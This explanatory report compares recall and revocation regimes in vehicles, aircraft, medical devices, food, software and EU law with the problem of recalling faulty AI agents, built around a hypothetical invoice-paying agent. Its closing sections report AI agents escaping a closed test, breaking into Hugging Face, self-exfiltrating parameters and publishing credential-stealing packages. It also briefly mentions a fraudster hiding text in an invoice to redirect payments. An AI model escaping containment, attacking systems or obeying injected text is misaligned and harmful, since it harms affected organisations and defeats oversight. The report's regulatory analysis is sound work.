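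Waymo can still operate on ordinary streets under the ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the ban lasts until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo must now prove that its cars are ready to return, whereas in June it decided this for itself. A similar order could let the invoice agent keep reading invoices but stop it from sending payments until someone outside the company had seen evidence that version 14 worked.

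### Aircraft: no flight until the repair is done

Aviation regulators have more direct control. When the US Federal Aviation Administration or its European counterpart, EASA, finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive identifies the affected aircraft by model, part number or software version and sets a deadline for the required work. Operators must record the work in each aircraft's maintenance records, and they cannot legally fly the aircraft past the deadline until the work is done.

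On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer called the ELAC. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to a place where they could do the work.

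About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. Airlines fixed most of them by rolling the software back from version L104 to the earlier L103+, which took a few hours per aircraft. Others needed new hardware. On 1 December Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, so airlines had fixed more than 98% of the affected aircraft in about three days.

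Airlines could move this fast because an approved earlier version existed and an aircraft earned nothing until it was repaired. A US car owner can usually ignore a recall letter and keep driving. An agent that must renew a permit to keep running would be more like the aircraft than the car. But finding the problem had taken 29 days, and a strict repair deadline doesn't shorten the investigation.

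### Medical devices: severity classes and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls by how badly the product could hurt someone. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Class | Risk | Comparable fault in a hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | It orders ten times the prescribed dose |
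| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | It books some routine scans a week late |
| III | Harm to health is unlikely | It misspells the ward's name on letters |

This scale doesn't fit version 13, which loses money but seldom endangers anyone's health. Classes for agents would have to account for financial loss and whether the agent's actions can be reversed.

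A manufacturer or importer that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a risk to health must report the action to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. To check completion, the company asks some or all of those who received the device whether they got the notice and acted on it. The share it must contact depends on the risk. The FDA closes the recall once it is satisfied with the result.

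Most medical devices carry a unique device identifier. One part identifies the model and its maker, and the other gives production details such as the lot or serial number. For software sold on its own, the second part contains the version number, and users must be able to see the identifier on the screen. The bank in the invoice example has no such identifier to check.

Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can also ask the FDA to authorize planned changes in advance. Their "predetermined change control plan" describes each change, how the company will develop and test it, and its risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The invoice company could agree on a similar plan with its customers. It could then release a new model snapshot as soon as the snapshot passed tests on a fixed set of invoices, but it would always need customers'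 consent to change the agent's payment permissions.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorized by November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement. A recall of an AI-enabled device can concern its hardware or ordinary software, so these figures don't measure how often the AI caused the problem. They do suggest watching a new agent version most closely in its first months.

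### Food and consumer goods: finding the lot

Food producers mark each batch with a lot code. If a test finds bacteria in one lot of cheese, the producer can recall that lot and leave the rest on sale. Larger lots require less record-keeping, but producers throw away more good cheese in a recall. A release hash shared by all 40 customers works like a large lot, and the hashes for each customer's settings and memory divide it into smaller ones.

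A US food company generally has to report within 24 hours once it finds a reasonable probability that a food will cause serious harm. The FDA can order a recall if the company won't carry one out, but a different department regulates meat and poultry and lacks this power. For higher-risk foods such as leafy greens and soft cheeses, the FDA's traceability rule also requires each business in the chain to keep the lot code and be able to give the FDA its records within 24 hours of a request. The rule was due to apply from January 2026, but Congress told the FDA not to enforce it before 20 July 2028. Many businesses needed more time, and a lot code is of little use past the first business that doesn't record it. An agent's records have the same weakness when one service in a chain drops the identifier.

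Household goods are hard to recall when the company doesn't know who bought them. Companies must normally tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may be seriously hazardous. According to figures the commission presented in 2017, companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The overall rate was higher because it included goods in warehouses and shops, which are easy to find. The publisher of an open-weight agent should expect a rate closer to 6%, because the copies it would need to recall are already in users' hands.

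### How the regimes compare with agents

| | Vehicles (US) | Aircraft | Medical devices (US) | Food (US) | Hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Vehicle number or software version | Model, part number or software version | Unique device identifier | Lot code | Manifest hash, if the company calculates one |
| Authority to order | NHTSA; states can restrict robotaxis | FAA, EASA and other national regulators | FDA | FDA for most foods | Developer or deployer; governments' powers vary |
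| Trigger | Safety defect | Unsafe condition likely in the same design | Risk to health | Reasonable probability of serious harm | Often the company's own threshold |
| Speed | Report in five working days | Before the next flight, in an emergency | Report in ten working days | Report in 24 hours | Minutes to stop, days or months to repair |
| Reach | Letters to owners, or updates sent to the car | Every operator of the type | Buyers on the maker's records | Good in shops, poor in kitchens | Every hosted copy, but none outside |
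| Proof of completion | Quarterly repair counts | Maintenance record of each aircraft | Checks with recipients | Checks with recipients | Version logs and outside evidence, such as bank entries |

A hosted agent compares well with these products on speed and reach. Its greatest disadvantage is that stopping it doesn't undo its past actions. Tesla's customers had nothing more to do once they had the correction, but returning the 40 customers to version 12 still leaves about 70 payments in the wrong accounts. Food is a better guide here because a producer has to trace what has already left the factory. The 7,000 payments that version 13 made are in effect a production lot.

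Defects are also harder to define in agents, a problem that vehicle software already raises. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass some stop signs slowly without stopping. The function worked as Tesla had designed it. The company decided to disable it through a recall only after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Before Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall, it looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

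The invoice company would also have to choose what to compare its agent against. If its customers' clerks used to misdirect 2% of payments, version 13, which misdirects 1%, is better than the clerks but far worse than version 12. For Tesla, a law against running stop signs eventually settled the question. No comparable rule sets how many wrong payments an agent may make, so the company should write down an acceptable rate before release, when it has no faulty version to defend.

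Car parts also have a narrower purpose than AI models. A brake supplier knows what all its customers use the brakes for, but a model developer may not know that one customer's agent pays invoices while another's only summarises them. Misreading an account number would be dangerous in the first agent but harmless in the second. NHTSA's recall form for equipment has a space for other manufacturers that bought the faulty part. Waymo left it blank, but a model developer might have to list thousands of companies.

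## Learn from emergency fixes and revocations in software

Unlike makers of physical products such as brakes or cheese, software makers can send a fix to millions of computers in minutes, but they can spread a fault just as fast.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files that describe new attack methods to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a new version of one of these files, Channel File 291.

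According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules in the file could refer to 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed that value. One of the new rules required a particular value there. When Falcon tried to read it, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The tool that checked such files before release was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it let the file through.

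CrowdStrike reverted the faulty update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were safe. But Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, or about 109,000 for each minute it was available. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

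A crashed computer could repair itself only if it stayed on long enough to download the corrected file. Some did so after a restart, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised using a network cable because a wired connection starts sooner. Others crashed every time they started. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) points out that code in the kernel can't fail and restart like an ordinary program. Somebody had to repair those machines by hand, for example by starting them from a prepared USB drive. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key.

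| Time since release | Progress |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike reverts the file |
| About 3 days | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 5.8 days | More than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations are online |
| 10.8 days | About 99% are online |

The percentages make the recovery look slightly better than it was because they include machines that never crashed. Each is the number of Windows installations of Falcon online as a share of the number online before the update. If half the machines had crashed, 97% online overall would mean that 94% of the crashed machines had recovered. The number online also normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it can't show when the last machines came back.

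Even so, recovery took about 200 times as long as stopping the update, and Microsoft (2024) had more than 5,000 support engineers working on it. The invoice company should likewise plan separately for how long it needs to stop version 13 and how long it will be until the last supplier has been paid. A rehearsal that ends when version 12 is running measures only the first.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered Channel File 291, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files too. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it tried each new release on 40 customers first but sent every system prompt edit to all 400 at once.

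A staged release would have helped CrowdStrike much more than it helped with version 13, because a crash is obvious at once, while only checks revealed version 13's wrong payments. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and still taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Microsoft has since added a feature that connects computers to its servers to look for a repair when they repeatedly fail to start, according to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*. Directions on Microsoft (2025) warns that computers with encrypted disks will probably still require individual work. An agent installed on customers' own computers needs a similar safeguard, such as a separate updater that can restore the last working version even if the agent won't start.

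### Why browsers miss revoked certificates

When a browser opens a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that confirms the site controls its address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. If a thief steals a certificate's secret key, or the authority finds that it didn't check the owner properly, the authority has to revoke the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires.

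The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets deadlines for revoking certificates. An authority has 24 hours for the most serious faults and five days for others. Under the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, an authority must accept problem reports at any hour and, within 24 hours, give its preliminary findings to whoever reported the problem. After recording a revocation, it has 24 hours to publish an updated list of revoked certificates.

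Browsers need a way to find out that a certificate has been revoked. Lists of revoked certificates were bulky, so engineers developed the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser check a single certificate. It became a standard in 1999, but the leading browsers took years to adopt it. Certificate authorities got used to receiving few requests and spent little on the servers that answered them, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. When browsers did start sending requests, the servers were often slow or unavailable.

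Browser makers responded by letting the connection continue if no answer arrived, a policy called "soft-fail". About 10% of checks fail because of network errors, according to a comment on denschub's *Sites serving revoked TLS certificates*, a Mozilla bug report. An attacker who controls the connection can also make the check fail on purpose. SSL.com's *How Do Browsers Handle Revoked SSL/TLS Certificates?* therefore calls soft-fail checking ineffective against a determined attacker. An answer that does arrive may be out of date, because the rules let it stay valid for up to ten days. The rules also recommend, but don't require, that people relying on a certificate check its status.

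Browser makers now collect revocation data and send it to users' browsers in advance, but coverage varies. In a Let's Encrypt forum thread, *Revoked Test Certs Show "Valid"*, a user opened a test site with a revoked certificate in Brave, Edge and Safari and saw no warning. Another participant said Firefox did show one. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes the system behind Firefox's warning and calls Firefox the only browser with fast and comprehensive revocation checking. *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) notes that Mozilla had a reason to hurry, because Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues the most certificates, was about to stop supporting OCSP.

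Expiry works without any of this, because a browser can compare the date in the certificate with its own clock. The industry has therefore been shortening certificates' lives. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027, according to CyberArk's *TLS Certificate Validity Cut to 47 Days* (2025). It will reach 47 days by 2029, according to Sectigo's *Resource Library*. Certificates that last seven days or less are exempt from the 24-hour revocation rule, so an authority can let a faulty one expire. Short lives only partly replace revocation, because a thief could still use a stolen seven-day certificate for most of a week.

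### DigiCert's mass revocation

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 certificates because of a missing underscore. Some customers had proved that they controlled an address by adding a random code to its public records. In one version of this check, the code had to begin with an underscore so that it could never match a real address. Since 2019, part of DigiCert's system had failed to add the underscore or check for it. DigiCert (2024) acknowledged that the chance of a match was practically negligible, but the rules still required revocation within 24 hours.

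DigiCert filed a preliminary report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but didn't notify customers until 22:36, about 20 hours later. The company later explained that only one team could search the certificate data, and that team wasn't readily available when the problem was discovered. DigiCert counted the 24 hours from 22:36. If it had counted from the preliminary report, customers would have had less than four hours to replace their certificates.

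The revocation affected 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. Some took the warning email for a scam, and others said they never received it. Most customers replaced their certificates by hand. On 30 July, DigiCert (2024) said that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all of theirs in time without interrupting critical services. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that the revocation could disrupt websites and applications.

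One customer, Alegeus, which runs benefits portals for employers, sued DigiCert in Utah and obtained an order postponing the revocation of its certificates for up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Alegeus argued that millions of people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, while a short delay would not harm DigiCert. It also called the deadline "self-imposed", although the industry's rules set it. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides on the case, notes that the court did not have all the contract documents. DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke certificates without notice.

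Less than an hour after the order, DigiCert extended the deadline for every customer to as much as 120 hours. According to the company's incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), it had planned to refuse all requests for more time, so it had not recorded which customers had a good reason. Once it allowed one exception, requests arrived faster than staff could assess them. DigiCert finished revoking the web certificates on 3 August, five days after notifying customers.

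A commenter on the report argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards, which would have prevented the lawsuit. Doing so would also have cut people off from their healthcare accounts without warning. In this case the delay was probably less harmful than a sudden revocation, because the fault carried almost no risk. The argument for a fixed deadline is that a certificate authority deciding case by case has a commercial reason to be lenient with its customers.

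Setting deadlines by severity would make more sense for agents. A version that leaks bank passwords might have to stop within an hour, while one that misspells suppliers' names could have a week. The invoice company should also decide in advance which customers qualify for extra time. Several people on each shift should be able to produce the list of customers running version 13, so that getting the list doesn't take 20 hours.

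### One-hour and one-year credentials

The invoice agent logs in to the bank with a credential that a thief could copy. The thief can use it until it expires or until the bank learns that it is no longer valid, whichever comes first:

exposure = the smaller of (time left before expiry) and (time to notice + time to revoke + time for the bank to find out)

Suppose the company notices the theft after three days and takes another day to revoke the credential. The bank then relies on an old "valid" answer for another ten days, the maximum for web certificates. The bank also limits each copy of the agent to 100 payments of €2,000 in any 24 hours.

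| | One-hour credential | One-year credential |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before expiry, at most | 1 hour | 365 days |
| Time to notice, revoke and inform the bank | 14 days | 14 days |
| Longest exposure | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Most the thief can send | €200,000 | €2.8 million |

The one-year credential gives the thief 336 times as long to use it. Faster revocation helps, but even if the bank learned of the revocation immediately, the exposure would still last four days, mostly because of the time taken to notice the theft. If nobody noticed, it could last a year.

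The possible loss falls by much less than the exposure, because a thief can make all 100 payments within the hour. A limit of ten payments an hour would cap the loss from a one-hour credential at €20,000.

Short-lived credentials need a reliable renewal service. If each of the 400 copies renewed its credential every 30 minutes, the service would handle 19,200 requests a day. If the service failed, the company would have at least half an hour to repair it before any agent lost access. The company must also prevent a thief from renewing a stolen credential, which it can do by keeping the renewal key somewhere the agent can't read it. An attacker who takes over the whole server may still be able to request new credentials.

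The renewal service can also help with a recall. Version 13 is a genuine agent, so it would normally keep receiving new credentials. If each request included the release hash, the service could refuse every request from 91fe, and all 40 copies would lose access to the bank within an hour.

### Removing malicious packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages that other people publish in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The invoice agent's runtime could easily contain several hundred of these packages. An attacker can publish a package with a name similar to a popular one, or take over the account of someone who maintains a trusted package.

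On 8 September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages after tricking a maintainer into giving up his login. The new code redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker by replacing the recipient's address. The malicious versions were available for about two hours. Together, the packages normally had more than two billion downloads a week, or about 24 million every two hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions, and automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, so the figure doesn't measure how many computers ran the malicious code.

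When a registry removes a package, it stops new downloads from its own servers. The package remains on computers that have already installed it, and other servers may keep copies. PyPI also offers a milder measure called yanking, which hides a release from most new users but still supplies it to projects that specify that exact version. This resembles a withdrawal, because existing users can keep using the release. If a package has stolen passwords, neither measure undoes the theft, so anyone who ran the package has to replace them.

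A removal can also break software that was working. In March 2016 a developer took down left-pad, an npm package with 11 lines of code, and thousands of projects that depended on it could not be built until npm restored it.

A dependency list shows a company which packages its software contains, including the ones those packages depend on. When researchers disclosed a dangerous flaw in the logging package Log4j in December 2021, many companies didn't know which of their programs used it, and some spent weeks looking. With a dependency list for each program, they could have searched for "Log4j". The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many digital products to keep such lists.

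The current package list isn't enough when a bad package was available only briefly. Suppose the invoice company built its agent at 14:00 with the malicious version of chalk and again at 18:00 with a safe one. The 18:00 list would show only the safe version, although the earlier build might already have leaked the bank credentials. The company needs to keep the list from every build alongside its release hash. It can then find the bad build and use the payment records to see which customers ran it.

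The list also can't show whether a faulty part of a package ever ran. Finding out takes logs or a closer look at the code, though the list narrows the search.

### What works for agents

Some of these mechanisms already suit agents. Others cover only the parts of an agent that resemble ordinary software.

| Mechanism | Use for agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Work unchanged | Nothing, if the renewal service can refuse a recalled version |
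| Revocation of credentials | Works unchanged if services check reliably | A list of recalled versions that banks and other services can check |
| Package removal | Works for the agent's code | A way to withdraw faulty prompts, stored memories and tools on other companies' servers |
| Dependency lists | Work for the agent's code | An agent bill of materials that covers the other parts |
| Round-the-clock problem reports | Could work with little change | A duty to answer them, and a contact that outsiders can find |
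| Automated repair of computers | Works for agents that won't start | A way to reverse payments, messages and other outside effects |

A list of recalled versions would let a bank refuse payments from release 91fe even if the invoice company couldn't reach every copy. To avoid the problems that browsers had, the bank should download the list regularly instead of asking a server about each payment, and hold payments if its copy is too old. The list wouldn't stop an agent that reported a false hash, so the bank would need evidence such as a hardware attestation for agents it didn't trust. Somebody would also have to decide who could add a version to the list, since a false entry could put a competitor out of business.

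Removing a faulty tool is harder when it runs on another company's server, because a registry has no package to take down. The invoice company can refuse to connect to the server, but the tool's other customers may never hear about the fault. Tool providers would need to give each version an identifier and notify everyone who had used a faulty version.

The certificate rules also have a means of enforcement that agents lack. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks the rules, which would make its certificates useless to most customers. They use this power sparingly. Google's Chrome team said DigiCert's delay alone was not a reason for enforcement. Banks could agree to refuse agents from companies that ignored recalls, but a company whose agents only write reports or answer customers' questions may not depend on any service with that much power over it.

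## Meet the legal duties to log, report, correct and recall

Industry rules require certificate authorities to revoke a dangerous certificate within 24 hours. Lawmakers have set no comparable deadline for AI agents in general. An agent maker's legal duties depend on where it sells the agent, what customers use it for and what kind of harm results. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but it has postponed many of them, and few would apply to the agent that pays invoices.

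### When an agent is high-risk

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model is essentially a set of trained parameters, and a system is a product built around a model. The Act has no category for agents, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, starts with how the Act's definitions apply to them. An agent in use is normally a system, but the Act's duties to keep logs, report incidents and correct faults fall mainly on systems it classes as high-risk.

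A system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a product law listed in Annex I of the Act requires an outside body to assess it. A system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. An Annex III system can be exempt from this classification if it only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, and doesn't profile people.

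Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. The rules on general-purpose models would still apply to the developer of the model it uses. If the software company built another agent on the same model to rank job applicants, that agent would be high-risk.

Agents sold for general office work are harder to classify. Whether one counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended, as shown by its instructions and advertising, but a customer may use it for a high-risk purpose such as ranking job applicants. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer who does this can take over the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over documents, describe known failures and give technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of service ruling out such use could therefore leave the customer responsible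 for recalling a system that only the original provider can inspect or repair. It is unsettled whether that sentence is enough when the provider knows that customers ignore it.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The regulation's text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

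That exception matters for agents because their makers change them often. Suppose a company sells a recruitment agent in November 2027 and edits its prompt every week. The manifest hashes would prove that each edit changed something, but somebody would have to judge whether any change was significant. The company should keep the manifest of the version on sale on 2 December 2027, because a regulator would need to compare later versions with it.

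### Keeping logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its daily operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and those contents don't include the system's version. Providers would still be wise to log the release hash, because a log that couldn't distinguish version 12 from version 13 would be a poor way to identify a modification.

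Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19*. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26. Both duties start on the postponed dates. With a hosted agent, the software company controls most of the logs, and the customer may hold only what it has downloaded.

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period. Logs kept for only the six-month minimum would be gone before a dispute that reaches court a year later, so a company that follows the minimum should still set a longer period for the short record of which version acted.

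### Reporting serious incidents

For high-risk systems, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to report an incident to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, as soon as the provider establishes a likely link between the system and the incident. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach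 of consumers' rights across several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

Suppose an agent that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack too low in the queue and the patient dies. The ambulance service, as deployer, must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think using it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

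The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule restricts investigations, not emergency stops, so the provider could still return every ambulance service to an earlier version once it had copied the faulty version's memory.

The start date of this duty is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, because the July regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but did not postpone Article 73. The duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, though, and those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before then, but this isn't explicit in the regulation.

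The official guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft for comment until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### Correcting or recalling a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 20* is the Act's closest equivalent to a carmaker's recall duty. A provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system in breach of the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. This duty also applies only from the postponed dates.

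Article 20 applies when a system breaches the Act, whether or not it has caused harm. Because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, a recruitment agent that misread 1% of applications might breach it even if nobody had complained. The provider chooses the remedy, so it could return customers to an earlier version instead of ending the service. The article lists disabling and recalling as separate options, although the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling.

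A regulator can also act when a provider doesn't. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a market surveillance authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days and may be shorter under other product law. The company must do this for every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can restrict or recall the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act prohibits.

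The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* also gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex, the procedure also covers prohibited systems and systems that break the Act's transparency rules and present a risk. An authority could therefore use it against some agents from that date, before the high-risk rules begin.

Version 13 would misdirect about 420 more payments in fifteen working days, which is usually three weeks. An authority can set a much shorter deadline, but Article 79 probably wouldn't apply to version 13, because lost money alone doesn't threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.

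The July regulation also changed who enforces these rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts, and systems in products covered by Annex I. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is built on Anthropic's own model. The invoice agent uses another firm's model, so a national authority would be responsible for it.

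The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, including the power to order a recall. It must tell the national authorities concerned before it restricts or recalls a system. It can charge a company that ignores an order up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

### Incidents and recalls involving models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to have. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these developers to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that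 the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover this duty.

Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can discuss the problem with the provider before the Commission makes a request, and the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding. The article sets no deadline, and the Act doesn't require providers to recall a faulty model on their own initiative.

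Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model recall would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. If the Commission had the invoice agent's model recalled, versions 12 and 13 would both stop working, and the software company would need a fallback that used a different model.

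### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI reported the July break-in to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes this uncertainty to the definition of a serious incident. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems, then used the same term when they added the rules on models. Of the four results in the definition, only serious harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none.

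The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, and give cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters as examples. The Code of Practice requires signatories, including OpenAI, to make a first report within five days if a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to such a breach.

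Neither document binds a court, and the Code is voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI still finds the Commission's reading persuasive, because regulators need these reports to learn of dangers they can't see themselves. The institute also argues that the reading covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own parameters.

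It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that nobody can buy. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawyers and lawmakers were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules.

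The Institute for Law & AI sees a way around it. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, two days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, OpenAI's report also had to cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage, because the report would otherwise leave out the main cause.

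This argument works for July's break-in, but only because a few of the agents used a public model. If they had all run on the research model, Küsters's reading would be much harder to rebut. A developer's most capable model is often unreleased, so this is a serious gap in a rule meant to warn regulators early.

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that the uncertainty affects what the company reports to regulators. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. The unclear definition may be one reason, but OpenAI hasn't explained its decision.

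The institute wants the AI Office to state that attacks by models count, and to cover near misses that reveal a greater risk. It also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report, as aviation does. That would encourage reporting, although a regulator would have to make sure companies couldn't escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it.

### Security flaws, personal data and compensation in the EU

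Other EU laws can apply even if an agent isn't high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

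From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product doesn't meet the Act's security requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. Unlike the reporting duty, this duty generally doesn't cover products sold before that date unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

A purely hosted agent is generally outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If the invoice company also gave customers a program to install, the Act could cover the program and any hosted functions it needed to work. Version 13's misdirected payments would still not trigger a report, because they come from an ordinary error. But if a fraudster hid text in an invoice to make version 12 pay him, and it did, he would be exploiting a vulnerability, and the company would have 24 hours to send its first warning.

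Companies must also report breaches of personal data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that under EU and UK data protection law, an attack can be a reportable breach even if no person carried it out, because the definition includes accidental disclosure and depends on a failure of security, whatever the cause. An organisation that decides how to use the data has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that only handles data for its customers, as the invoice company probably does, must tell those customers without undue delay.

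The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A person whose home agent deleted private files could claim the cost of recovering them. The invoice company's customers would have to rely on their contracts to recover their payments, because only individuals can claim under the directive and it doesn't cover purely financial loss.

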